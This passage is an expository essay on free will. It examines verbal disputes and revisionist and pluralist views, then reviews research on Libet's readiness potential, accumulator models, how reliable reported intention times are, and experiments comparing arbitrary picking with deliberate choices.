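Suppose Nadia is a sceptic about free will and Owen is a compatibilist, and neither may use the phrase "free will". Nadia says that nobody made themselves the kind of person they are, so nobody deserves to suffer for what they have done. Owen says that most adults can recognise reasons and act on them, and that people with this ability deserve blame when they do wrong. The table lists what they might still disagree about.

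| Question without "free will" | Do Nadia and Owen disagree? | Is it empirical? |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone create their own character from nothing? | No, both say nobody did | No |
| Can most adults change what they do when they see a good reason to? | No, both say they can | Yes |
| How often do influences that people are unaware of override their reasons? | Perhaps | Yes |
| Do conscious intentions help to cause important actions? | Perhaps | Yes, once they agree on what counts as an intention |
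| Would crime rise if courts stopped punishing people because they deserve it? | Perhaps | Yes |
| If determinism is true, are people ever able to do otherwise? | Probably | No, it depends on what "able" requires |
| Can a wrongdoer deserve to suffer even if no good comes of it? | Probably | No |

Several empirical questions remain after the ban, but whether people have free will is not one of them. Nadia and Owen could settle all of these questions and still disagree about what wrongdoers deserve.

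They should then repeat the test on "deserve", because people also use "moral responsibility" in incompatible ways, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. Owen may mean only that blaming wrongdoers is a fair and useful part of living together. Nadia may accept that and object only to suffering for its own sake, in which case they already agree. Chalmers suggests that J. J. C. Smart, a compatibilist, and Derk Pereboom, a sceptic, may be a real example of such a pair. He thinks that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen, the author of the Basic Argument, may really disagree about responsibility. So a disagreement over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair of people and substantive for another.

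The result also depends on who takes part. If a libertarian replaced Owen, the list would include whether any decisions are undetermined, which is partly a question for physicists and neuroscientists. The test therefore doesn't show that the whole debate is about words, and it gives researchers a more useful list of questions than "Do we have free will?"

### Repairing the concept or dividing it

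Chalmers accepts that some arguments about words are worth having. Whether an act counts as "torture" affects how people treat whoever did it, even when everyone agrees about what happened. "Free will" may be similar, since people told they lack it may conclude that they can't control what they do.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas would keep the term "free will" but change what it means. His view, revisionism, distinguishes what people now think free will is from what they ought to think it is. He believes that ordinary thinking includes libertarian ideas that we have no good reason to accept, and his 2013 book *Building Better Beings* proposes doing without them. In his revised sense, free will is roughly the capacity to recognise moral considerations and govern one's behaviour by them in the circumstances. Physicists similarly kept the word "atom", which originally meant "uncuttable", after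 they found that atoms have parts.

This makes much of the concept testable again. Psychologists could examine whether a person has the capacity and whether, for example, extreme stress removes it. Vargas also justifies praise and blame partly by their effects, because he thinks they help people respond better to moral considerations. Researchers could test that too, for instance by comparing how children's behaviour develops in schools that use blame differently. Evidence that blame made people defensive and no better at noticing what they owed to others would seriously weaken his justification.

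But no experiment can show that the revised concept keeps enough of the old one. Someone who cares about free will because she wants to know whether punishment is ultimately just will say that Vargas is using the old name for something else. He needs a moral argument to answer her, so he offers one. This need for a moral argument also distinguishes revisionism from the natural-kind reply, which looks to the underlying nature of free acts to fix the meaning.

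Pluralists see no need to choose a single replacement for the concept. Balaguer, in *Free will as an open scientific problem*, defends his stipulated terms by pointing out that astronomers can find out what the solar system is like without using the word "planet". Researchers could likewise report separately on conscious initiation, reasons-responsiveness and undetermined choice. A psychologist might find that a patient starts most actions consciously but responds badly to reasons, without having to decide whether to call him free.

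Of all the replies, pluralism restores the most testability, though unevenly. Researchers can test reasons-responsiveness now, but they may never be able to test undetermined choice. Strawson's kind of responsibility needs no test, because his argument either rules it out or fails for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain. Under pluralism, a judge with a separate report on each capacity still has to decide whether to punish the defendant, and she can't learn from the reports which capacity should count.

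### Explaining the feeling of freedom

In a series of blog essays in 2008, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that when a question seems impossible to answer, we can instead ask what happens in people's minds that makes them think there is a question. For free will, that means explaining how the brain produces the feeling that more than one future is open.

In his own explanation, any planner choosing an action must list the actions it could take, predict where each would lead, and pick one. While comparing them, it has to label them all as reachable, even if it is a deterministic program whose choice is already determined. Yudkowsky thinks people experience this label as a fact about the world. As Ruth stands on the platform with the wallet, she imagines keeping the money and handing it in, and each seems open to her because her brain has labeled both as things she could do.

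Strawson imagines that you are on your way to buy a cake with your last ten pounds, and outside the shop someone is collecting for Oxfam. It seems completely up to you what happens next, and Strawson says this feeling persists even if you believe in determinism and accept the Basic Argument. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's account, in which the feeling comes from the process of choosing and not from a theory about it.

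Yudkowsky thinks that once we fully understand where the feeling comes from, no further question will remain. That doesn't seem to follow, because Nadia and Owen could both accept his explanation and still disagree about whether a thief deserves to suffer. Explaining the feeling also doesn't show that it is wrong, and Yudkowsky himself thinks that people do determine their choices by deliberating.

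Yudkowsky's hypothesis about the mind can be tested against Lloyd's suggestion that people feel free because they can't predict their own decisions. An experimenter could find diners who always order the same dish and know that they will order it tonight. Half would read the whole menu and imagine eating several of the other dishes, and half would order at once. All of them would then rate how open the choice had felt. If Lloyd is right, both groups should give low ratings, because everyone knew what they would order. If Yudkowsky is right, the diners who imagined the alternatives should give higher ratings than those who ordered at once.

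## Whether the readiness potential marks a decision, and whether people can date their intentions

After Nadia and Owen gave up the phrase "free will", they could still disagree about whether conscious intentions help cause actions. Libet's evidence shows that an intention comes too late to start a movement only if the readiness potential begins when the brain starts the movement and W is accurate. If either condition is false, even someone who agrees that a free act needs a conscious start can reject his conclusion.

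### Urges, intentions and decisions

In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele quotes Libet's claim that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at least, prepare to initiate" an act before the person is aware of it. The second half of this claim is much weaker than the first, because preparing to do something isn't deciding to do it. For example, a goalkeeper facing a penalty bends her knees before she has decided which way to dive.

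With Brass and Furstenberg, Mele separates decisions from intentions. He also separates both from urges. An urge is a felt pull that a person can resist, while an intention settles what the person will do, whether or not they had to decide. Someone with an itchy nose at a job interview may have a strong urge to scratch it but never intend to.

Libet's students mostly described an "urge" or "wanting" rather than a decision. Mele suggests that the brain activity half a second before the movement may lead to an urge or a decision without itself being either. If it only produces an urge, it need not threaten the idea that people consciously initiate their actions, because people don't consciously choose their urges anyway.

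Mele uses reaction times to argue that Libet's students probably formed the intention to move *now* at about the time they reported, after the readiness potential began. Haggard and Magno asked people watching a Libet clock to move when they heard a signal, and their muscles became active 231 milliseconds later on average. They could form the intention to move *now* only after the signal, so on average it took less than 231 milliseconds to produce the movement. If Libet's students had formed the same kind of intention when the readiness potential began, it would have taken more than twice as long. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because people waiting for a signal may already have prepared the movement.

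### How noise can look like preparation

Mele's suggestion leaves open what the early part of the readiness potential is. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argued that it may be mostly random fluctuation. In their model, activity in the motor system drifts up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. In each small step of time, the activity x changes by:

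Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

I is a constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. k is the leak, which drains away more activity the higher x is. ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step and averaging zero, and c sets the size of this noise. Δt is the length of each step, a thousandth of a second.

Schurger and colleagues set the push at 0.11, the leak at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.298 because these values reproduced how long their participants waited before moving. Without noise, the activity would level off at I/k, or 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the person would never move. With c at 0.1, the noise typically carries the activity about 0.1 above or below that level. The activity will therefore cross the threshold before long, but the model does not fix the time in advance.

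When recordings are lined up at the moment of movement and averaged, these fluctuations form a ramp. In a simplified, invented example, a coin toss every quarter of a second moves the activity up or down by one unit, and the person moves when it reaches 5. The table shows the end of four trials.

| Steps before the movement | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
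| Trial 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Trial 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Trial 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The average is flat at first and then climbs for the last second, although every step was a coin toss. Activity that has just reached 5 must have been at 4 one step earlier and at 3 the step before that. Seven steps before the movement in trial 2, the activity was also at 4, but then it fell back. Nobody would have singled out that moment, because no movement came right after it. If an experimenter averaged from randomly chosen moments, the coin tosses would cancel out and there would be no ramp. As *Predict or classify* points out, working back from the button press also leaves out the urges that people suppress.

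Schurger and colleagues propose that the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. On average, their participants dated the urge to move to 152 milliseconds before the press. If the model is right, people become aware of the decision at about the time the brain makes it, rather than well afterwards.

### Clicks and movements that never came

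A curve that fits the data is weak evidence on its own, so Schurger and colleagues also tested a new prediction. If activity drifts up and down throughout the trial, it should sometimes be near the threshold even when the participant is not about to move. A participant who has to move suddenly at such a moment should be quicker than usual.

The researchers repeated Libet's task with 13 people, but sometimes interrupted the wait with a click that meant "press now". They compared the fastest third of each person's responses to the click with the slowest third. In the half-second before the click, the EEG was more negative on the fast trials, as it is in a readiness potential. The participants couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they didn't know when it would come. If the click came just as they were about to move, they said "coincidence", and the researchers excluded those trials.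 If readiness grew with waiting, the fast responses would have come later in the trial than the slow ones, but they didn't.

In 2010, Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller compared EEG activity before decisions to move and decisions not to move. Participants waited for a tone and then decided on the spot whether to tap a key. The EEG signs before the decision were no stronger when people decided to tap than when they decided not to. Trevena and Miller concluded that these signs are not specific to preparing a movement, and that Libet's results are therefore not evidence that the brain initiates movements unconsciously.

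A difference between their task and Libet's weakens this conclusion. Libet's students chose when to move, while Trevena and Miller's participants waited for a tone and then chose whether to move. They may all have prepared to tap while waiting, even if they then decided not to. The result shows that preparation need not lead to movement, but a different signal might still precede a decision about when to move. Lavazza cites a related study in which Alexander and colleagues recorded readiness potentials before decisions that involved no movement, and found that adding a movement did not significantly change the size of the potentials.

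Trevena and Miller had also studied a later signal, the lateralised readiness potential, in 2002. It is the difference in electrical activity between the two sides of the brain that appears when someone prepares to move one hand. The reported intention came before this signal. So the order that worried Libet can reverse when researchers use a signal more closely tied to the movement.

### Was there an early decision after all?

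Schurger and colleagues wrote that their study shows the readiness potential *could* reflect spontaneous activity, not that it does. In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) say they think many later writers have forgotten this. Haynes's group predicted button presses from brain scans, but he and his colleagues say they are not trying to bring the readiness potential back into the free will debate.

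They object that nobody has observed the fluctuations on single trials. Researchers infer them from averages, and a model without them fits about as well. In that model, the linear ballistic accumulator, chance sets a starting level and a rate of climb once, at the beginning of the trial, and the activity then rises in a straight line. In the version that Bogler and colleagues simulated, the person moves when the activity reaches a threshold of 6,000. From a starting level of 2,000, this takes 4,000 steps if the activity rises by 1 at each step, and 2,000 steps if it rises by 2. The starting level and rate therefore fix the moment of the movement from the start, perhaps several seconds before the person reports any urge.

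This model also produces a curve like the readiness potential and a realistic spread of waiting times. It predicts the click result too, since a click that arrives when the activity is already high should get a faster response. The click experiment is evidence against the idea that the activity appears only in the last second or two before a movement, but it can't show whether the brain settles the time of the movement early or late.

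Bogler and colleagues also think that summaries of the accumulator model exaggerate the role of noise. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the constant push had added an average of 0.7 units by the time the activity crossed the threshold. The noise had added nothing on average, because it sped up the short trials and slowed the long ones. More than half the simulated movements came within the first five seconds, before the activity had levelled off, so it's misleading to describe the activity as hovering near the threshold until a random fluctuation pushes it over. The noise does explain all the variation in when the simulated movements occur. But "noise" may only mean that researchers don't know the causes, and the model can't show that the fluctuations are undetermined.

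Later modelling has made the fluctuations more realistic. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), Schurger replaced the independent random steps with noise in which each value resembles the previous ones, as in real brain recordings. In 2024 Jake Gavenas, Uri Maoz and colleagues simulated a network of individual neurons that excite and inhibit one another. Clusters of neurons competed, slow connections kept their activity going, and ramps appeared without a trigger about two seconds before a threshold crossing. In this model, neurons that ramp together should also fire together before the ramp begins, and the researchers found this pattern in recordings of single neurons in people's medial frontal cortex.

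Those recordings are better evidence than a scalp average because they test a prediction about individual cells, but they don't show that fluctuations started the movements. Maoz told Medical Xpress (2024) that researchers tend to think they have found a causal mechanism when it may be "really just a correlation". In *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025) obtained similar ramps in a model based on the anatomy of the frontal and temporal cortex. They describe the debate between early-decision and late-decision accounts as ongoing.

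Several recent experiments suggest that the readiness potential is at least partly preparation. *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement* (2026) reports that when 28 people bent their elbows against a resistance, the potential grew as the load increased and was smaller when the movement lasted longer. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) varied how well 36 people could predict the sensory result of pressing a button. They concluded that the potential carries information about the result the participants expected. Random drift towards a threshold does not obviously explain either effect.

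*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) combined the two views. It reported Haggard's skipping experiment, in which the EEG varied less before chosen skips than before instructed ones. The accumulator model could reproduce that pattern only if the noise shrank before a self-initiated action, and something other than chance would have to cause that reduction.

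None of this restores Libet's reading, which requires the readiness potential to begin at the time of a decision. The load and prediction experiments are evidence about what the readiness potential contains, but they do not establish when the decision occurs. People who know they will have to lift a heavy weight can be prepared for it throughout the trial, whatever determines exactly when they lift it. The evidence is now against treating the onset as a decision by default, although an early decision remains possible.

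### How well people can date an intention

The other half of Libet's comparison depends on participants reading a clock. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 43 studies with a total of 804 participants. It adjusted the times to count from the start of muscle activity, as Libet's did.

| What the studies compared | Studies | Average difference (ms) | 95% confidence interval (ms) |
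|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity begins before the reported intention | 6 | 479 | 344 to 614 |
| Brain activity begins before the movement | 6 | 698 | 409 to 987 |
| Reported intention comes before the movement | 33 | 122 | 89 to 156 |
| Reported movement comes after the actual movement | 33 | 13 | 1 to 24 |

(The figures don't add up exactly because they come from different sets of studies.)

The order of events that Libet found has held up. But the comparison in the top row, which matters most for free will, is based on only 53 people. Small studies with weaker results also appeared to be missing, and correcting for this reduced the gap to 422 milliseconds.

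W also depends on how experimenters ask for it. People who reported an "urge" gave an average time of 160 milliseconds before the movement, while those who reported an "intention" gave 98, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants who answered with a mouse or keyboard gave an average of 131 milliseconds, compared with 56 for those who answered aloud. This difference is less likely to be due to chance, but the studies also differed in other ways.

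In experiments by Dominik and colleagues and by Sanford and colleagues, the reported time of intention (W) depended on what participants had done before. Those who had already spent a session reporting when they moved dated their intentions clearly earlier than their movements, as Libet's students did. Those who began by reporting their intentions gave about the same time for both. Perhaps practice with one kind of report helped people tell the two experiences apart, or perhaps people who had already dated their movements assumed that an intention should come earlier.

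Events after the movement can also change W. In 2007, Hakwan Lau and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse over the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in planning movements, either as people moved or 200 milliseconds afterwards. Pulses at both times made W slightly earlier. In 2009, William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button, which made the press seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. When participants instead watched their hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds, they dated the decision 44 milliseconds later.

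A beep can't change when an earlier urge began, so it must have changed how people remembered or worked out the time. Banks and Isham concluded that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted. A shift of 44 milliseconds is far too small to close a gap of 479 milliseconds, but it does show that W is partly a reconstruction. Nobody knows how large the other errors in W are.

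Libet's finding that awareness takes about half a second to develop raises a similar doubt. *Decoding time from space* (2026) explains that he thought people nevertheless experience a touch as happening when it reaches the skin. If people also backdate their urges, W is the time they assign to the urge, not the time they became aware of it.

### Asking people without a clock

Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett avoided clock readings in an experiment published in 2008. Participants moved a finger whenever they liked while tones sounded at random times. If a tone came when they were already thinking about the next movement, they had to cancel that movement. Otherwise, they were to ignore the tone.

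The experimenters could then infer the timing of intentions from the movements that people completed. A tone doesn't prevent a movement if it sounds before an intention has formed or too late for the person to stop. A tone between those two points leads people to cancel, so few completed movements should have had a tone in that period. That gap starts when people could first recognise an intention and ends when they could no longer stop.

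By this method, people could recognise an intention about 1.4 seconds before moving, roughly ten times as early as the time they reported using the clock. The readiness potential usually began even earlier. Matsuhashi and Hallett's participants may have had a faint intention that they noticed only when a tone made them check, while W may be the moment when an intention becomes strong enough to notice unprompted. But the tone might also have made people think of moving when they hadn't been.

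*Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* compares the tone and clock tasks and shows that the brain measure is no steadier than the reported times of intention. The average readiness potential began 1.9 seconds before movement in the tone task and 2.9 seconds before it in the clock task, even though the researchers kept only the clock trials that participants called spontaneous. Libet's figure for spontaneous movements was about half a second. The gap between the readiness potential and the reported intention therefore depends heavily on how each is measured.

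The tone experiments also leave unclear what people are aware of during the early build-up. In 2019, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues linked early awareness of preparation to the readiness potential, but *Probing for Intentions* concludes that the early potential does not reflect such awareness.

### An intention without a movement

In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) separated intentions from movements by studying a man paralysed in all four limbs. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. When a computer detected that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. The researchers could switch off the stimulation, so that he intended to move but didn't, or close his hand when he hadn't intended it. Over 12 sessions he used a clock like Libet's to date his intentions, his movements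 and a tone that followed them.

When everything worked normally, he dated his intention 71 milliseconds before his movement. When the researchers blocked the movement, he dated the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than usual. The computer had detected an intention in both cases, so the movement itself most likely shifts the reported time of the intention towards it. The shift is much larger than the one Banks and Isham produced, but it comes from one man who had spent years controlling his hand through a machine.

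On the trials without movement, the cells in his motor cortex began firing more strongly an average of 14 milliseconds after his reported intention. Noel and colleagues say the increase in firing and the reported intention largely coincide, give or take about 120 milliseconds. Taken at face value, this supports the view that people become aware of an intention at about the time the motor cortex becomes active, rather than long after.

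However, the match depends on leaving his reports uncorrected. He dated his hand movements about 455 milliseconds too early. Libet corrected W for the errors his students made in timing a pulse on the skin, and the same kind of correction would date this man's intentions about 455 milliseconds later. The firing would then have started more than 400 milliseconds before he became aware of the intention. Nobody knows whether he misdated intentions by as much as movements, so the experiment is consistent with either order. It also does not rule out earlier activity elsewhere, such as the activity Fried found in the supplementary motor area, because the motor cortex is the last part of the cortex to act before a movement.

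### What would settle each question

Researchers could test the early-decision and late-decision models with recordings clear enough to follow one movement at a time. In the ballistic model, two readings are enough to predict when someone will move. If the activity rises from 3,000 to 3,500 in half a second, it will reach the threshold of 6,000 in another two and a half seconds. In the accumulator model, the same two readings don't determine the time, because new noise keeps arriving. The recordings would have to include long periods without movement, to show how often the same build-up fades away. Experimenters could also raise the activity slightly at random moments and see whether people moved sooner.

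If the early-decision model proved correct, researchers would still have to ask whether the early decision was unconscious, because a participant might plan to press "in about three seconds" and then describe the press as spontaneous. If participants had no such plan, anyone who thinks a free movement must begin consciously would have evidence that these movements are not free.

Confirming the late-decision model would remove the sceptic's main evidence, but it would not show that conscious intentions start movements. Schurger and colleagues suggest that people can report W fairly accurately because the brain estimates when its own activity crossed the threshold. In that case, the awareness might record the start of the movement without contributing to it. If random noise determined the timing, libertarians would still face the luck objection.

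To settle the question about W, researchers would need an intention whose real starting time they knew. Surgeons who produce an urge to move by stimulating an awake patient's brain could ask the patient to use a clock to report when the urge began. This would show how far reported times differ from the time of stimulation, though not exactly how long the urge took to become conscious. If the clock and tone methods then produced the same result after correction, researchers would have good reason to trust it.

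Even an exact W would give only the order of events. To show that awareness affected the action, experimenters would have to change awareness without changing the earlier brain activity, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

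## Whether findings about arbitrary movements extend to reasoned choices

Most of the experiments have studied movements people make for no particular reason, while the dispute about free will is mainly about choices people make for reasons. Even if awareness plays no part in starting a wrist movement, it might still play a part when someone chooses a career or decides whether to report a crime. To reach a general conclusion, a sceptic has to assume that the findings about movements also hold for these choices.

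### Picking and choosing

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes them as saying that people choose when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences". People pick when they have no preference. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of apparently identical sweets from which you may take only one. You have a reason to take a sweet, but no reason to take one rather than another. Similarly, Libet's students had agreed to flex their wrists but had no reason to do it at one moment rather than another.

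Sunstein thinks people pick all the time, in supermarkets and even in voting booths. Ullmann-Margalit adds that picking isn't always trivial. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients may have to pick, even though a life depends on it. And choosing can be trivial, as when someone who prefers tea to coffee orders tea.

Robert Kane thinks free will depends on self-forming actions, which are unlike arbitrary choices such as taking a sweet from a bowl. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) says these actions happen when we are torn between competing visions of what to do or become. For example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. Her conscience makes her want to stop and call for help, but she is also ambitious and wants to keep going. She strongly wants to do both, so she isn't indifferent.

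Kane suggests that this conflict stirs up chaos in her brain, which makes it sensitive to undetermined events in single neurons. He imagines two networks of neurons, one for each set of reasons, which interfere with each other until one reaches a threshold. Whichever network reaches it, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, and for her own reasons.

On this view, experiments on wrist movements leave out the decisions that matter most. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* challenges Kane's distinction between self-forming actions and acts determined by a person's character. It argues that his own assumptions imply that all choices are undetermined. If so, evidence that trivial choices are determined would count against his theory.

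### Choosing where $1,000 goes

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, directly compared picking and choosing. They recruited 20 people active in their communities and promised them that real charities would receive real money. Participants first rated 50 non-profit organisations by how much they would like each to receive $1,000. They then saw 360 pairs of causes and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided.

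In the deliberate trials, participants chose which organisation should get the $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, each organisation would get $500 whichever key they pressed, and the researchers asked them to ignore their preferences. The displays and the key presses were otherwise the same. Half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart on a seven-point scale, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart. The table gives the results for the 18 people whose data the researchers analysed.

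| Kind of decision | Average time to respond | Presses that matched earlier ratings | Clear readiness potential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy | 2.13 seconds | 99% | No |
| Deliberate, hard | 2.52 seconds | 83% | No |
| Arbitrary, easy | 0.98 seconds | 54% | Yes |
| Arbitrary, hard | 1.00 seconds | 49% | Yes |

The lateralised readiness potential, the later signal linked to preparing a particular hand, did not differ between deliberate and arbitrary trials, so participants seem to have prepared their hands in much the same way in both. This makes it hard to treat the earlier potential as a general sign that the brain is about to make a voluntary movement.

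Maoz and colleagues explain the difference by extending the accumulator model. They suggest that random fluctuations in the motor areas trigger the press only in arbitrary trials. In deliberate trials, the trigger is activity elsewhere in the brain that reflects how much the person values each cause. The fluctuations in the motor areas could then be at any level when the person presses, so their average is nearly flat.

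The evidence that the potential is smaller before deliberate choices is stronger than the evidence that it is absent. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit the presence of an effect with how well they fit its absence. A value of 1 means they fit both equally well, and the researchers took values below 0.33 as substantial evidence of absence. Their main analysis was inconclusive, giving 0.47 for hard deliberate choices and 0.97 for easy ones. A second analysis, using a different baseline, gave 0.332. Tests for a downward slope in the last second gave clearer evidence of absence, at 0.09 for the hard choices and 0.31 for the easy ones.

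Deliberate choices also took more than twice as long as arbitrary ones, which might have affected the readiness potential. The researchers therefore compared each person's faster deliberate trials with their slower arbitrary ones. This cut the gap in average response time to about a quarter of a second, but the difference in the readiness potential remained.

The stakes of each choice were lower than $1,000 because lotteries decided which choices counted. If every entry was equally likely to win, any one choice had a 1 in 360 chance of directing $20 and a 1 in 7,200 chance of directing $1,000. On average, each choice directed about 19 cents. The experiment also varied reasons and consequences together, since the deliberate trials had both and the arbitrary trials had neither. Researchers could separate them by adding arbitrary picks with high stakes, like the doctor's, and reasoned choices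 with low stakes, like tea or coffee.

Maoz and colleagues did not ask participants to report when they became aware of deciding, because such reports are unreliable and watching a clock can change the size of the readiness potential. Their results therefore cannot show that conscious thought plays a larger role in deliberate decisions than in arbitrary ones. They accept that some earlier brain activity must lead to a deliberate choice, since denying this would imply that the mind works apart from the brain. They conclude that anyone who generalises from arbitrary decisions must now show that the same signals appear before deliberate ones.

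Fong and colleagues cite studies that found the opposite, with larger readiness potentials before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. Henz, Kutz and colleagues (2015), in *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, found an extra slow negative signal when people had to deliberate before pressing a button. But people in that task pressed right if a colour word matched its ink and left if it didn't, which takes thought but involves following a rule rather than weighing reasons. Some of the disagreement may come from researchers using "deliberate" to mean different things.

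### Free and forced balloons

To compare free choices with judgements about what people see, Fong and colleagues told participants to collect balloons for a rainbow-themed party. On free trials, participants saw a balloon with two colours and chose one. On forced trials, they saw only one colour and had to take it. On both kinds of trial, they pressed the same key with the same finger once they had decided, and reported the colour afterwards.

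When people judge what they see, an EEG signal over the back of the head builds up as they gather evidence. It rises faster before quick responses than before slow ones, but reaches about the same level just before the response in both cases. Fong and colleagues found this pattern both in free trials, where participants chose freely, and in forced trials, where they had only one option. They also found a similar pattern in activity over the motor cortex, and no reliable difference between free and forced trials just before the response. Participants took 1.10 seconds on average to respond in free trials and 0.86 seconds in forced trials.

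The similar signals on free and forced trials could come from work common to both, since people on forced trials still had to identify the colour, commit to it and remember it. The similarity therefore doesn't establish that free choices are no freer than forced ones. Similar build-ups can also have different causes. Brass, Furstenberg and Mele propose that one mechanism serves both arbitrary and deliberate decisions, driven mostly by random fluctuations in arbitrary decisions and by preferences and goals in deliberate ones.

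The study doesn't refute Maoz and colleagues, because it compared having two options with having one. Both experiments could be right if different sources of activity feed into similar final stages. The study also found no typical readiness potential at the top of the head in either condition, but this isn't evidence for or against Libet, because the researchers processed the recordings in a way that weakens widespread signals. The balloon choices fall somewhere between picking and choosing, since many participants followed their preferences or a strategy but very little depended on the colour.

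### Moral choices and the same equations

In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) scanned participants' brains while they alternated between making moral choices and judging what they saw, using the same stimuli for both. The same kind of mathematical model, in which evidence builds up until the person responds, fit both kinds of decision. The researchers used it to measure how strongly the options conflicted in each decision.

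The brain activity that tracked this conflict differed between moral and perceptual choices. In some areas, including the temporoparietal junction, which helps people think about what others believe and want, the signals for the two kinds of conflict ran in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of choice share a computation but that the brain carries it out in fundamentally different ways. Studying the brain activity behind one kind of choice may therefore not show how the brain makes the other.

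Even if one model described both wrist movements and moral choices, a brain signal that comes before the movements might not come before the choices. But the study doesn't show that moral choices are freer, because scans of blood flow are too slow to establish whether awareness came before or after a decision, and because the perceptual choices were not arbitrary, unlike those Libet's students made.

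### In defence of simple tasks

In *Beyond Volition*, Patrick Haggard (2023) says that people criticise experiments like Libet's, "often rather naively", for studying only meaningless actions. There is a good case for starting with such actions. Geneticists learned a great deal about human heredity from fruit flies, which breed quickly and are easy to control. A wrist movement is also easy to repeat and time. Because participants have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, differences between the options can't explain when they move. Libet saw this as an advantage, because he thought that outside factors should not determine a completely free action.

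Experiments on simple tasks can refute the claim that every voluntary act begins with a conscious intention, because one kind of voluntary act that begins unconsciously is enough to disprove it. The sceptic needs to generalise from these tasks only when arguing that no act, or no important one, begins consciously.

The comparison with fruit flies is harder to defend here. Geneticists could generalise from flies because flies and people inherit genes in much the same way, but the donation experiment calls into question whether arbitrary picking and reasoned choosing share a mechanism. Simple tasks are a reasonable place to start, but researchers can't tell how far the results extend without also studying more complicated ones.

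Haggard himself wants to extend the simple tasks. He suggests studying how people solve complex problems to reach goals that do not yet exist. His group has used verbal fluency tasks, in which people come up with words, to study actions that people generate from a wide range of possibilities. It has also turned Libet's task into a competitive game, in which people learned to reduce biases in how they acted, seemingly without explicitly understanding the rules they were using. That result would trouble someone who thinks free action requires conscious reasoning, but much less someone who thinks it requires only a sensible response to circumstances.

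### Who should care about the missing signal

If a free act must begin with a conscious intention, the donation experiment removes some of the evidence against free will, because Libet's main signal is weak or absent before the choices people care about most. But other unconscious activity might still settle those choices before the person is aware of deciding.

On a reasons-responsiveness account, the key presses matter more than the EEG. Participants nearly always followed their ratings when the choice was easy and the money depended on it, but largely ignored them when nothing depended on the choice. This is the kind of flexibility the account requires, and it would remain even if a large readiness potential had preceded every deliberate choice.

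The hard deliberate trials are the most relevant to libertarians who care most about conflicted decisions, because they come closest to Kane's businesswoman and Balaguer's torn decisions. The match is still not very close, since people followed their ratings 83 per cent of the time. Maoz and colleagues needed slightly more noise in their model to fit the hard choices than the easy ones (0.11 compared with 0.08), which is the direction Kane would expect. But a setting of 0.09 fit the hard choices almost as well, and the arbitrary trials needed about twice as much noise as either kind of deliberate trial. As with the original accumulator model, the noise isn't evidence that anything was undetermined.

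The difference between the signals has no bearing on Galen Strawson's argument that nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

### An experiment on decisions that matter

To find out whether Libet's order of events extends to reasoned choices, researchers would have to study picks and important choices in the same people. An experiment might go like this:

1. People who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons make real decisions with a lot at stake. In some they have reasons on both sides, and in others they have no reason to prefer either option.
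2. At random moments a tone sounds, and they say whether they have decided and which way they are leaning.
3. The researchers look for brain activity that reliably shows which option the person will take.
4. On some trials, after that activity appears, the person learns of a good new reason to take the other option.

If the activity nearly always came before people reported any decision or leaning, for choices as well as picks, the order Libet found would extend to choices. If it came first only for picks, the sceptic could no longer generalise from picks to choices. Step 4 bears on free will defined as responsiveness to reasons. If good new reasons almost never changed the outcome, the result would threaten free will in this sense too.

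Parts of this are already possible. The UCSF players weighed treasure against bombs while electrodes recorded their brain activity, though their choices affected only a game score. *High-frequency broadband activity in a distributed set of regions encodes subjective value* (Ma, 2026) reports recordings from inside the brain during risky choices. Activity at partly separate sites tracked how much people valued an option and how hard the decision was.

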